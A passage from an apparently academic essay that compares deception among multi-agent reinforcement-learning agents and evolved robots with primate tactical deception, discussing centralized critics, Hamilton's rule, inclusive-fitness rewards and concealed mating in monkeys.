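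If one team member heads for the target while the other wanders, the adversary can find the target by following the first. But if each team member goes to a different landmark, the scene looks the same whichever landmark is the target, and the adversary can only guess. The second agent loses nothing by acting as a decoy, since the team needs only one agent at the target.

Lowe and colleagues compared MADDPG with DDPG, the single-agent method it builds on. In DDPG, each critic receives only its own agent's observation and action. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each side got within a small distance of the target.

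| Team | Adversary | Team, 2 landmarks | Adversary, 2 landmarks | Team, 4 landmarks | Adversary, 4 landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 94.4 | 39.2 | 81.5 | 28.3 |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 92.2 | 16.4 | 69.6 | 19.8 |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 68.9 | 59.0 | 35.7 | 32.1 |
| DDPG | DDPG | 74.7 | 38.6 | 18.4 | 35.8 |

Lowe and colleagues report that MADDPG teams deceived the adversary about 94% of the time with two landmarks, and that DDPG teams never deceived MADDPG adversaries. In the DDPG runs they illustrate, one agent went straight for the target and the adversary followed, while its partner went elsewhere.

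The 94.4% in the table is how often the team reached the target, not how often it fooled the adversary. An adversary that picked one of the two landmarks at random and always reached it would succeed half the time, so the MADDPG adversary's 39.2% is about what one would expect if the team's movements revealed nothing about the target. The DDPG adversary's 16.4% is well below chance. The team may have lured it to the wrong landmark, or it may often have reached neither. The second explanation is a real possibility, because in a separate communication task, listeners trained without a centralized critic tended to drift to the middle of the landmarks.

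### Deceivers and detectors both gain

With two landmarks, a centralized critic helped the adversary about as much as it helped the team. Switching the team from DDPG to MADDPG lowered the adversary's success by 20 to 22 percentage points, depending on the adversary's method, while switching the adversary raised its success by 20 to 23 points. When both sides switched, the adversary reached the target 39.2% of the time, compared with 38.6% when both used DDPG.

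Neither the deceiver nor the victim has such a critic in primates, so the rows to compare are those in which both sides use the same method. The 16.4% comes from a case where the two sides use different methods, which has no counterpart in a primate group.

The cancellation does not always occur. With four landmarks, the adversary's success fell from 35.8% to 28.3% when both sides switched, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The team's own success rose from 18.4% to 81.5%, so much of its gain came from being able to reach the target at all. The result was similar in a task where one agent sends a partner one of two messages, encoded with a key that only those two share, while an eavesdropper tries to read it. The eavesdropper was right 67.6% of the time when all three used DDPG, but only 52.1% when all three used MADDPG, barely better than guessing.

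A likely reason is that hiding took at least two agents in these tasks and detection took only one, so a method that makes coordination easier helps the hiders more. That advantage may not carry over to primates, where one animal can deceive others on its own by giving a false alarm call or pretending to see something on the horizon.

The agents' behaviour is also a modest form of deception. Whiten and Byrne would class it as concealment, and it involves no false signal like a capuchin's deceptive alarm call. It also isn't fitted to what a particular victim can see. The adversary observes every position, and a fixed rule such as "take one landmark each" works wherever the adversary is. The agents therefore don't need to make the adjustments that the baboon behind the rock had to make.

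The trick's success also depends on the victim's training. Lowe and colleagues trained some adversaries as ensembles of several sub-policies, with one chosen at random for each episode. Against teams with a single policy, the ensemble adversaries averaged 5.55 frames at the target, compared with 4.25 for ordinary adversaries. Varied training made them harder to fool, even though the teams also had centralized critics.

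### What the extra information changes

Switching from DDPG to MADDPG gives the critic more information and also changes how well it can learn from old records in the replay buffer, which both methods use. A record may show that heading straight for the target worked well, when the reason was that the adversary had not yet learned to follow. The DDPG critic can't account for this, so it keeps learning from results that no longer occur. The record stays accurate for the MADDPG critic because that critic also receives the adversary's action. Part of MADDPG's advantage may therefore come from fixing a problem that methods without a replay buffer don't have.

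Lowe and colleagues also argued that a centralized critic makes the updates less noisy. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, challenged this and the wider belief that such critics foster cooperation. They proved that, once the critics have converged, centralized and decentralized critics give the actors the same update on average. The key step is

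$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\, Q(h_i, h_j, a_i, a_j)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\; \mathbb{E}[Q \mid h_i, a_i]\right]$$

where $h_i$ is what agent $i$ has observed and done so far, and $j$ stands for everyone else. The inner expectation on the right is what a decentralized critic learns. The actor's term depends only on $h_i$ and $a_i$, so it makes no difference to the average whether the critic averages over the other agents beforehand or the updates do so over many samples.

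In the bush game from earlier, suppose the receiver follows the signal 80% of the time, so a sender that lies eats 80% of the time. A decentralized critic learns to value a lie at 0.8. A centralized critic takes the receiver's move as an input, so it values the lie at 1 when the receiver follows the signal and at 0 when it doesn't. Both critics' values average 0.8, so the average push towards lying is the same, but the centralized critic's values vary from sample to sample, which makes the updates noisier. Lyu and colleagues proved that, in general, converged centralized critics give updates with at least as much variance as converged decentralized ones.

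The centralized critic has an advantage when the receiver changes. If the receiver becomes suspicious and follows only 30% of signals, the decentralized critic's 0.8 is out of date, and it has to learn a new value. The centralized critic has learned that the sender eats when the receiver goes to the empty bush, which is still true. Lyu and colleagues describe a trade-off between steadier policy updates and a more accurate critic. In an arms race, where the other side keeps changing, accuracy may matter more than it did in their cooperative tests.

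They also showed that a centralized critic does not help the actors reach the best joint outcome, even when it has learned that outcome's value. In the Climb Game, two agents earn 11 if both choose the first of three actions, but lose 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. Against a partner that acts at random, the first action earns about −6.3 on average and the third about 3.7. The centralized critic soon learns that the best joint choice is worth 11, yet agents trained with either kind of critic settle on the third action. Agents could fail to learn a deception that needs a partner for the same reason. In most of their other cooperative tasks, the two kinds of critic performed similarly, and where they differed, the decentralized ones were often more reliable.

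These proofs assume a shared reward, converged critics and data from the current policies, whereas MADDPG was built for rivals and learns from old data. The averaging step does not depend on the reward being shared, so it should also hold for a deceiver and a victim with separate returns. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a longer treatment, again concludes that such critics do not by themselves improve coordination. However, *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (McAlinden, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes earlier findings that a critic given the simulator's underlying state, instead of the agents' histories, can bias the updates. Such a critic can change the direction of learning as well as the noise.

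McAlinden and colleagues studied agents that must cooperate with teammates outside the learner's control. During training they gave the critic these teammates' histories, which the actors never receive. The average update stayed the same, but the variance could go down, which seems to contradict Lyu and colleagues. The difference lies in how each method uses the critic. Lyu and colleagues weight the update by the critic's prediction, so extra information makes the weight jump around. McAlinden and colleagues subtract the prediction from an estimate of the return, so information about the teammates can cancel out luck. If the same return estimate is used with either critic, the extra information reduces variance when

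$$\rho > \frac{\sigma_V}{2\sigma_Q}$$

Here $\sigma_V$ measures how much the value of the situation varies with the teammates' histories, $\sigma_Q$ measures the same for the value of the chosen action, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two values. In the cooperative experiments, the better-informed critics matched or outperformed the others.

*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) is the recent study closest to deception. Fan and Farina trained agents on games with hidden information and strictly opposed interests, including poker and Liar's Dice, in which players make claims about dice that the opponent cannot fully see. The critic had full information, while the actors had only their own. Fan and Farina attribute the benefit to lower variance, and their new method uses the critic to average over the players' possible future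 actions. On three mid-sized games, the method reduced exploitability, the average amount a player could gain by switching to the best reply, by more than 15% relative to every baseline. Access to hidden information cannot explain the whole gain, because one baseline, MAPPO, already had a centralized critic.

They did not measure how often the agents bluffed. But if a centralized critic only makes learning less noisy, it doesn't change how much bluffing the game rewards, and it should bring agents closer to that amount, whether that means bluffing more than before or less.

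### Independent learners can hide the target too

Later experiments support this view. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* includes the two-landmark task, with a fixed adversary trained with MADDPG. It also includes two pairs of methods, one based on A2C and the other on PPO. The methods in each pair differ mainly in whether the critic is centralized, and all four learn from current experience instead of a replay buffer. The table gives the team's best average return (higher is better).

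| Method | Decentralized critic | Centralized critic |
|---|---|---|
| A2C, shared networks | 12.12 | 12.06 |
| A2C, separate networks | 10.80 | 10.88 |
| PPO, shared networks | 12.17 | 11.30 |
| PPO, separate networks | 11.17 | 12.04 |

The centralized critic made almost no difference with A2C. PPO scored worse with it when the agents shared networks and better when they did not. MADDPG scored 8.97 with shared networks and 8.81 with separate ones, below every entry in the table. A team evidently does not need a centralized critic to do well at this task.

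The comparison has limits. The return combines reaching the target with keeping the adversary away, so it does not measure concealment alone. The adversary never learned, so there was no arms race. The A2C and PPO teams had ten times as much experience as the MADDPG teams, to make up for not reusing old data. Each team member could observe all positions and the target, which left little for a centralized critic to add. A centralized critic might matter more where agents cannot see what their victims see.

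Other studies support the same conclusion. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) found that independent PPO agents matched or beat centralized methods that reuse old data. Its "physical deception" task is actually Spread, a cooperative task with no adversary. In *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (2021), a modified form of DDPG raised the team's success rate against a MADDPG adversary from 68.9% to 95.2% and cut the adversary's from 59.0% to 45.1%. Other changes to DDPG can thus close most of the gap that Lowe and colleagues found.

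A centralized critic therefore probably increases deception somewhat when deception requires coordination and the training method reuses old experience. There is little evidence that it does so in other cases, and it can help victims just as much. Because this effect comes from learning, it would produce a false positive mainly if deception would benefit primates but they would never discover it.

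### Agents that have to estimate one another

Lowe and colleagues also tried a variant that is closer to what an animal could do. In it, agent $i$ does not have access to agent $j$'s policy and builds a model of it, $\hat{\mu}_i^j$, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{o_j, a_j}\left[\log \hat{\mu}_i^j(a_j \mid o_j) + \lambda H(\hat{\mu}_i^j)\right]$$

The first term rewards the model for giving high probability to the actions agent $j$ took. The second term, the entropy $H$ with a small weight $\lambda$, discourages the model from becoming too certain. The critic uses the modelled policies in place of the real ones to estimate future returns.

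The models were imperfect, but agents that used them succeeded as often as agents with access to the true policies, and learned almost as fast. However, the test was a cooperative task in which a speaker tells a listener which landmark to approach, so neither agent had a reason to hide anything. The formula also still contains $o_j$, the other agent's observation, so agent $i$ is given what its partner sees and has to infer only how the partner responds to it.

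A large part of the problem for primates is working out what the other animal sees. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Actor-Critic with Generative Inference* (2019) has agents fill in missing information about one another. In its version of physical deception, agents too far away to see another agent use a generative network to guess its position. This is still easier than judging what the other agent can see.

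Training would be closer to primate conditions if each agent could learn about its rivals only from their visible behaviour, such as where they move and which way they face. If agents trained this way still adapted their concealment to a particular victim, they would have had to use that behaviour to infer what the victim could see.

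## No kinship: relatedness and honest signals

Primates often live among relatives. In many monkey species, females spend their lives in the group they were born in, alongside their mothers, sisters and cousins. An animal that cheats a relative harms a carrier of some of its own genes. Agents in multi-agent training usually have no relatives. Even when they share one set of weights, the standard update credits each agent only with its own return, as in the donation game, so it doesn't penalize an agent for the loss its lie causes another.

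### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favors an act that costs the actor something and benefits another individual. Such an act spreads if

$$rb > c$$

Here $c$ is the reproductive success the actor loses and $b$ is the reproductive success the recipient gains. The relatedness $r$ is how much more likely than chance the two are to share a gene. It is 0 for strangers, 1/8 for first cousins, 1/2 for full siblings and 1 for clones. *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications* explains the rule in terms of genes. A gene spreads if it leaves more copies than the alternative versions do, no matter which bodies carry them.

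Suppose a monkey finds fruit and can call or keep quiet. If it calls, it loses food worth 1 and a listener gains food worth 3. Selection favors calling if the listener is a full sibling, because $rb$ is 1.5, which is more than the caller's loss of 1, but favors silence if the listener is a half-sibling, because $rb$ is only 0.75.

By the same arithmetic, a lie is worthwhile only if $g > rl$, where $g$ is what the liar gains and $l$ is what the victim loses. In the bush game, the fruit is worth the same to both agents, so $g$ equals $l$ and lying is worthwhile against anyone except a clone. Kinship favors honesty only when the victim would lose more than the liar gains. If the victim is starving and the fruit is worth three times as much to it, a sibling should tell the truth but a cousin should still lie. To deter a cousin, the victim's loss must be more than eight times the liar's gain.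 Relatives therefore have less reason to mislead one another than strangers do, but the effect fades quickly as kinship becomes more distant.

Costs and benefits are hard to measure in the wild. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams, 2014) notes that there have been few empirical tests of Hamilton's rule, and hardly any in cooperatively breeding vertebrates. In a simulation, the experimenter can set the costs and benefits. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) describes simulated groups of eight small robots that pushed food items to a wall. Each robot's genes determined whether it kept the reward for an item or shared it among the other seven. The researchers combined five levels of relatedness ($r$) with five ratios of cost to benefit ($c/b$) and let 20 populations evolve under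 each combination for 500 generations. Sharing became common when $r$ was greater than $c/b$ and rare when it was smaller. When the two were equal, robots shared about half the time, as they had at the start. The rule held even though many mutations had large effects and interacted with one another, contrary to the assumptions of the usual derivations.

### Robots that evolved to signal

*Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) reported the first of the experiments on honest signalling about food, as opposed to food sharing. It simulated colonies of ten robots in an arena three metres square, with a food source and a poison source. Both sources glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Robots gained points near food and lost points near poison. They could also emit blue light, which others could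 see from a distance. Only eight robots fitted around the food, so a robot that attracted others risked being pushed away.

A neural network with 30 connections controlled each robot, and the robot's genes set the strength of each connection. Floreano and colleagues varied two conditions. Colonies consisted of either clones or unrelated robots, and the parents of the next generation were either the best 20% of individuals or all the robots in the best 20% of colonies. They ran each of the four combinations in 20 separate populations for 500 generations, and disabled the lights in control runs.

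In three of the four combinations, colonies did better with lights than without. Among clones under colony selection, 12 populations evolved to light up near food and 8 near poison, and the robots mostly responded appropriately to their own population's signal. Colonies of unrelated robots under individual selection did worse with lights than without. In all 20 of these populations, robots tended to light up far from the food, and in 17 of them other robots still approached the light.

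Unrelated robots evolved honest, useful signals when selection acted on whole colonies. Honesty depended on a robot's genes benefiting when its companions found food, which can result from either relatedness or colony selection. In reinforcement learning, pooling returns among agents plays a similar role.

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) followed the same setup generation by generation to explain why unrelated robots kept approaching a misleading light. They first made the robots emit light at random. As the robots became better at finding food, they gathered around it, which concentrated their blue light there, and other robots evolved to approach that light. The light had become a cue, which is information that an animal gives away without having evolved to do so.

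Mitri and colleagues then let light emission evolve. The light carried the most information about food in generation 16. Robots used it to find food and crowded around it, so selection began to favor robots that did not emit light while feeding. From about generation 52, robots were less likely to emit light near food than near poison. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never emitted light near food, though 11.2% emitted it for more than half the time they were there.

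The light always carried some information. As it revealed less, other robots responded to it less, so a robot lost less by lighting up while it fed. Selection against lighting up while feeding therefore weakened before it had removed the behaviour, and mutation kept reintroducing it. This could explain why a population can keep responding to a signal that is mostly useless.

By the functional definition, going dark near food is a simple form of concealment, and lighting up elsewhere is close to a crude lie. Neither shows much intelligence. The robots could not recognize individuals, and their networks had almost no memory, so their behaviour was not tailored to any particular victim. *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009) traces the lower performance to the 2.3% of robots with the most extreme responses to blue light. These robots scored 0.01 on average, compared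 with a best average of 0.29. By the end, the other robots evidently responded in ways that barely lowered their scores.

### Measuring reliability

The next experiment, reported in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2011), simulated populations of 100 groups of eight robots, with relatedness within groups of 0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 or 1. Intermediate values came from mixing clones, so a group with three copies of one genome, three of another and two of a third has a relatedness of about 0.25. Thirty populations evolved at each level for 500 generations, always under individual selection, and only six robots could fit at the food.

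To measure how much the lights revealed, Mitri and colleagues divided a robot's field of view into four quadrants and ranked them by how much blue light each contained. They then calculated $w_1$, the share of time steps in which the food lay in the brightest quadrant, $w_2$ for the second brightest, and so on. The reliability index $R$ compares the uncertainty in these shares, $H$, with its maximum:

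$$H = -\sum_{q=1}^{4} w_q \ln w_q, \qquad R = \frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}, \qquad H_{\max} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

If the food is equally likely to be in any quadrant, the light carries no information about where it is, and $R$ is 0. If the food is in the brightest quadrant 70% of the time and in each of the others 10% of the time, $H$ is about 0.94 and $R$ is about 0.32. If the food is always in the brightest quadrant, $R$ is 1.

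However, $R$ would also be 1 if the food were always in the *darkest* quadrant. The index measures how much a receiver could learn from the light, and a perfectly consistent lie is as informative as the truth to a receiver that reverses it. A low value does not by itself show deception either, because random lights also produce one. Interpreting the index requires knowing where the robots emitted light and how others responded.

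Relatedness correlated with reliability at 0.58 and with performance at 0.64. As relatedness increased, robots emitted more light near food and less near poison and elsewhere. In a control where robots could emit blue light but not see it, relatedness had no significant effect on performance. Unrelated robots that could see the light signaled less reliably than those in the control. The control robots still revealed the food's location by gathering around it with their lights on, because nothing selected against it. Among robots that could see the light, selection had removed this information. The comparison is good evidence that unreliable signals at zero relatedness were an adaptation to conflict, and not simply a failure to evolve a code.

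The total amount of signalling did not correlate with relatedness, so counting signals may not show how honest they are. Mitri and colleagues note that barn swallow chicks beg less intensely when their nest-mates are siblings, while ground squirrels give more alarm calls among relatives. Both patterns fit animals favouring their kin, because begging takes food from nest-mates and an alarm call helps the neighbours.

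Kinship does not guarantee that a signalling system will evolve, either. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, evolved pairs of robots with identical genomes and selected them as a team, so neither had any reason to mislead the other. When a compass pointed each robot to the food, they stopped using their signal, though only one run tested this. Without the compass, three runs in a small arena reached similar performance in three ways: a signal that referred to the food, a light that was always on, and no use of the signal. Agents in an artificial group may therefore be silent only because they have nothing useful to tell one another.

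### Evolved robots do not learn

These robots' connections stayed fixed throughout their lives, so they did not learn from reward. Behaviour changed across generations only because some genomes left more copies than others. Relatedness can affect this process without anyone programming it to, because when a robot guides its clone to food, the clone passes on the genome they share. In reinforcement learning, identical genes would have no such effect unless they also changed the reward.

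Other studies of evolved agents confirm that selection alone can produce favoritism towards kin. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots that evolved in pairs of clones came to help each other often. Unrelated robots helped less than they would have by accident, so they were actively avoiding helping.

In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) went further and removed the explicit score. Their agents lived on a large grid, ate plants to stay alive, and could reproduce when they had enough energy. Offspring inherited slightly altered copies of a parent's weights. Agents could also give food to a neighbour. In worlds where being fed prolonged infants' lives more, agents fed others more and favoured their own offspring more. This pattern weakened when agents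 couldn't tell which infants were their own, and it weakened more when newborns were placed at random on the map. Kin selection thus depends partly on relatives staying near one another, so an environment that scatters its agents at random would lose much of the effect even if they had genes.

### Writing kinship into the reward

A designer who wants kinship to matter in reinforcement learning has to put it into the reward. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded each agent at every step for every living agent, itself included, in proportion to the genes the two shared. The agents could gather food, attack one another and reproduce. They first learned to attack everyone. As families grew, relatives met more often and violence within families rose. The agents then began to spare their kin while still attacking others, and eventually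 old, infertile agents let younger relatives kill them for their food. Each agent's observation included its kinship to every agent in view, whereas a monkey has to infer kinship from familiarity, appearance or which animals the other spends time with.

A simpler version appears in *Toward Evolutionary Autocurricula* (2022) and in Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*. Each agent has a string of genes, which affect only its reward. The inclusive reward of agent $i$ is

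$$r_i^* = r_i + \sum_{j \neq i} h(g_i, g_j)\, r_j$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the agents' own rewards in the game, and $h$ is the fraction of positions at which the gene strings $g_i$ and $g_j$ match.

In Rosseau and colleagues' example, two agents with the strings 1111 and 1110 play a Prisoner's Dilemma. The strings match at three of four positions, so $h$ is 3/4. The table shows the result when cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3.

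| Choices | Own payoff | Partner's payoff | Inclusive reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 | 3.50 |
| Agent cooperates, partner defects | −1 | 3 | 1.25 |
| Agent defects, partner cooperates | 3 | −1 | 2.25 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded only with its own payoff does better by defecting, whatever its partner does. With the inclusive reward, it always does better by cooperating, by a margin of 1.25. In general the margin is $hb - c$, so cooperating earns more reward when $hb > c$, which is Hamilton's rule with $h$ in place of $r$.

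Rosseau and colleagues (2022) reported that agents in two network games behaved in line with established biological principles. In one game, 64 agents, each with a different string of six genes, learned a separate response to every opponent. They cooperated with opponents for whom $h$ was greater than $c/b$, and without the inclusive reward they all defected. In the other game, agents could not tell opponents apart, but groups with identical genes formed communities. Cooperation was more common with the inclusive reward and when there were fewer links between communities.

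There is a problem with using $h$ as relatedness. Relatedness measures similarity above chance, and two random strings with two equally common variants per position already match at half their positions. Such agents are strangers, yet the inclusive reward treats them like siblings. If $\bar{h}$ is the average match in the population, relatedness is closer to

$$r = \frac{h - \bar{h}}{1 - \bar{h}}$$

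With $\bar{h} = 1/2$, the strings 1111 and 1110 have a relatedness of 1/2 instead of 3/4. If the benefit of cooperating were 1.4 instead of 3, $hb$ would be 1.05 and the agents would cooperate, but $rb$ would be 0.7 and evolved animals would not. As a substitute for primate kinship, this reward would therefore suppress deception too much. A designer can easily fix this by subtracting the average match before weighting the rewards.

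Neither Abrantes and colleagues nor Rosseau and colleagues gave their agents signals they could falsify. A direct test could use the bush game with fruit that is worth more to the receiver than to the sender. If the reward weights the receiver's gain by $r$, senders should switch from lying to honesty once $r$ times the receiver's loss from a lie exceeds the sender's gain. The test would also show whether agents find that threshold by learning as reliably as Waibel and colleagues' robots found it by evolving.

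Language-model agents can also behave as if they had kin because they were prompted to. *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated hunter-gatherer society in which some agents were instructed to care for genetic relatives and treat everyone else instrumentally. When these agents give food to their offspring, their behavior fits Hamilton's rule, but it is not evidence that kin selection produced the disposition, because the disposition came from the prompt.

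### What families offer a deceiver

Leaving out kinship should inflate deception among agents that each maximize their own reward, because a lie that would harm a sister enough to be self-defeating in a primate group becomes profitable among strangers. This bias should be largest for species that live with many close relatives, since by the arithmetic above, distant cousins would behave almost like strangers.

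Leaving out kin also removes some of the situations in which deception is most demanding. Relatives form coalitions, which give a deceiver allies to manipulate. One of Whiten and Byrne's categories is using a third party as a tool against the target. For example, a youngster may scream as if an adult had attacked it, so that its mother drives the adult away from food. This relies on the mother's readiness to defend her offspring. Unrelated agents with separate rewards have no such defender unless they have learned to form alliances for other reasons.

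Rosseau and colleagues sketch a related possibility, which they have not yet tested. Suppose agents of type A share 60% of their genes with types B and C, while B and C share only 20% with each other. If food becomes so scarce that helping is worthwhile only between agents that share more than half their genes, A has reason to cooperate with both, and B and C have reason to fight. A might mediate between them or side with one to eliminate the other. This situation can't arise with fixed teams, because an ally's ally is always an ally. An agent in A's position might benefit from telling its two partners different things.

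Family members also have partial conflicts of interest. A chick and its parent both want the chick to survive, but the chick may want more than its share of the food. Because their interests overlap, the parent has a reason to keep listening, which gives the chick a chance to exaggerate. Biologists study such cases with the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which an individual with a resource decides whether to give it to a partner that may not need it. Deception may last longest when interests partly overlap, because a receiver with no shared interest has little reason to listen and a sender with identical interests has no reason to mislead.

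If so, leaving out kin could make crude lying more common and subtler deception rarer. The robot experiments cannot confirm this. Signals became more reliable as relatedness increased, but Mitri and colleagues did not measure how often robots misled one another at intermediate levels of relatedness. The robots also treated everyone alike, so they could not have tailored a deception to a relative.

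### Does relatedness favor a costly mind?

The hypothesis also depends on whether relatedness helps or hinders the evolution of a resource-intensive ability to manipulate others. *The coevolution of cooperation and cognition in humans* (dos Santos and West, 2018) models this mathematically. Each member of a group of size $n$ can give up $c$ to contribute $b$ to a common pool, which the whole group shares. Members can also give up $d$ for better cognition. Cognition may add $b_C$ to the value of a contribution, as when a clever hunter predicts what the prey will do. It may also let clever members take more than an equal share of the pool, and $g$ sets how strongly cognition affects a member's share.

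While clever individuals are still rare, the fitness function in the model implies that cognition spreads if

$$x\left[R\,b_C + (1 - R)\,g\,b\right] > d, \qquad R = \frac{1 + (n-1)r}{n}$$

Here $x$ is the level of cooperation in the population, from 0 to 1, and $R$ is an individual's average relatedness to its whole group, including itself. The first term is what cleverness adds to the pool, weighted by the share that reaches the individual and its relatives. The second is what cleverness lets the individual take from others, reduced because some of them are relatives.

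The table gives the left side of the condition for a group of ten in which everyone cooperates, with $b = 2$, $b_C = 0.5$ and $g = 0.1$ where they apply. All these values are invented. Cognition that costs 0.10 spreads wherever the entry is above 0.10.

| What cognition does | Unrelated group | Group of siblings | Group of clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only exploits others | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Only improves cooperation | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
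| Both | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Purely exploitative cognition spreads among strangers but not among siblings. dos Santos and West likewise found that relatedness always hinders cognition that only exploits. When cognition both adds to the shared pool and takes from others, relatedness helps if a clever individual adds more than it takes ($b_C > gb$). Exploitation also resembles an arms race. When everyone is equally clever, all receive equal shares, but a less clever mutant would lose part of its share, so the ability persists despite its fitness penalty.

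On this account, Machiavellian cognition and lying are both more profitable without kinship. But the table assumes full cooperation, and there is nothing to exploit when no one cooperates ($x = 0$). Before cognition evolves, cooperation spreads only if $Rb > c$. With $b = 2$ and $c = 0.5$, siblings cooperate ($Rb = 1.1$) but strangers do not ($Rb = 0.2$). Kinship thus makes exploitation less profitable, but it also helps create the cooperation that exploiters depend on.

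dos Santos and West suggest that human ancestors went through these stages in sequence. Cooperation first evolved among relatives in small groups, and better cognition then made it productive enough to last after groups grew and relatedness fell. A group at that later stage would offer cheats both a full pool and few relatives among their victims. The model does not include signals or learning, and its exploiters simply take a larger share, so it supports this sequence as a possibility and cannot show that it happened. dos Santos and West also note that kinship is not the only possible start, since a common threat from predators or rival groups could lead unrelated animals to cooperate.

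The designer of a training environment usually decides whether there are shared benefits to exploit. Leaving out kinship should increase exploitation if the rules make cooperation worthwhile for strangers, but can reduce it if cooperation would have needed kinship to get started. In Guo and colleagues' Clean Up, the mean return was 0 when each agent was rewarded separately, so there were no apples for a cheat to take.

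## No reproduction: mating, inheritance and the cost of a brain

Primates deceive one another over mates as well as food, but agents in multi-agent training have no mates to compete for. They also don't inherit a brain from parents or have a body that must supply it with energy. These differences affect deception separately, and not all in the same direction.

### Hiding from the dominant male

In many primate groups a dominant male tries to keep other males away from fertile females, which gives the females and lower-ranking males a reason to mate in secret. Geladas, monkeys of the Ethiopian mountains, do this on open grassland with nowhere to hide. University of Michigan's *Secret rendezvous* (2013) describes a three-year study of more than 200 of them. Mating pairs usually give loud calls that carry over 30 metres. When a female mated with a subordinate male, the pair called less often,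 and most such matings happened when the leader was far away. CBS News' *How baboons keep sexual infidelity hush-hush* reports that the sample included 93 of these matings and 939 with leader males. Leaders violently chased the pairs they caught but seldom mated with the female afterwards, so the researchers interpreted the attacks as punishment.

Other primates also adjust to who is nearby. *Oestrous females avoid mating in front of adult male bystanders* (Baniel, Delaunay and colleagues, 2019) reports that sexually receptive wild chacma baboons had an average of 0.19 adult males within five metres at ordinary moments, but 0.01 when they initiated a mating. *Female Chimpanzees Use Copulation Calls Flexibly to Prevent Social Competition* (Townsend, Deschner and Zuberbühler, 2008) reports that females called more when mating with high-ranking males, but suppressed their calls when high-ranking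 females were close by.

None of this requires an animal to know what another can see. Overduin-de Vries, Spruijt and colleagues (2015), in *Tactical deception to hide sexual behaviour*, tested whether macaques use that knowledge. They gave screens, most of them opaque, to two captive groups of rhesus macaques and two of long-tailed macaques, and usually moved the screens every day so that the animals could not learn one good spot. They recorded 965 sexual interactions between females and males other than the top-ranking (alpha) male. Only 14 took place near a screen, 6 on the side hidden from the alpha and 8 on the side he could see.

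The pairs used distance instead. Both partners were roughly five metres farther from the alpha male than at other times. The low-ranking males also moved farther out than usual, which suggests that the pairs were actively getting away from the alpha, and that the females weren't only visiting these males at the edge of the group, where they spend much of their time anyway. The table compares the possible ways of hiding with the results.

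| Way of hiding | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Females visit males at the group's edge | No deception | Does not explain why the males moved too |
| Both partners first move away from the alpha | Trial and error | Common |
| Mating near a screen, on either side | Trial and error | Rare |
| Mating on the far side of a screen | Trial and error, with a harder rule | No preference for the hidden side |
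| Hiding the whole body and checking on the alpha | Judging what he can see | No evidence |
| Reaching the screen by a detour while he watches | Manipulating what he knows | No evidence |

In an earlier experiment by the same group, long-tailed macaques stealing food did take account of what a competitor could see. Overduin-de Vries and colleagues suggest that hiding a mating may be too complex because two animals have to conceal themselves at once. That would fit poorly with the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which predicts the most sophisticated behaviour in the most complex social situations. They also offer a simpler explanation, that the monkeys rarely ended up behind a screen by chance and so had little opportunity to learn that it protected them.

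The study also suggests caution about Kummer's account of a female baboon who groomed a young male behind a rock. It is a single record, and she apparently did what these macaques almost never did.

Leaving out mating suppresses deception by removing a reason for it. Competition over food can partly replace that reason, since agents can hide food too. But most contests over food lack the three-sided structure of a secret mating, in which two animals can gain only by acting together and a stronger third will punish them if it notices. A designer could reproduce that structure with a reward that two agents can collect only jointly. Without it, training will probably produce less joint concealment and less strategic silence. Leaving out mating may have little effect on more sophisticated deception, because the macaques tracked what others could see when they competed for food but showed no sign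 of doing so when they mated.

### Selecting brains and training behaviour

A macaque that learns to keep its distance from the alpha male cannot pass the lesson on through its genes. Its offspring inherit a brain that may be able to learn the same thing, but they have to learn it themselves. Natural selection acts on the brain's ability to learn, and learning shapes behaviour within one lifetime.

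Reward training has only the second process, and in a form no animal has. The update changes the weights that produce behaviour, and the weights carry over between episodes even when the agent's memories do not. An agent can therefore accumulate what it learns over a million short episodes. If the macaques failed to use the screens because they had too little practice, an agent in the same situation might well learn to. This learning effect is inflating, and it should matter most for deceptions that rarely occur by chance.

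Another part of the hypothesis is that social competition made brains grow, and ordinary multi-agent training cannot test this. The designer fixes the number of units in the network before training, and training updates cannot add more. If the agents learn to deceive, the experiment shows that a network of that size can learn deception and that the game rewards it, but not that competition would have made a smaller network grow to that size.

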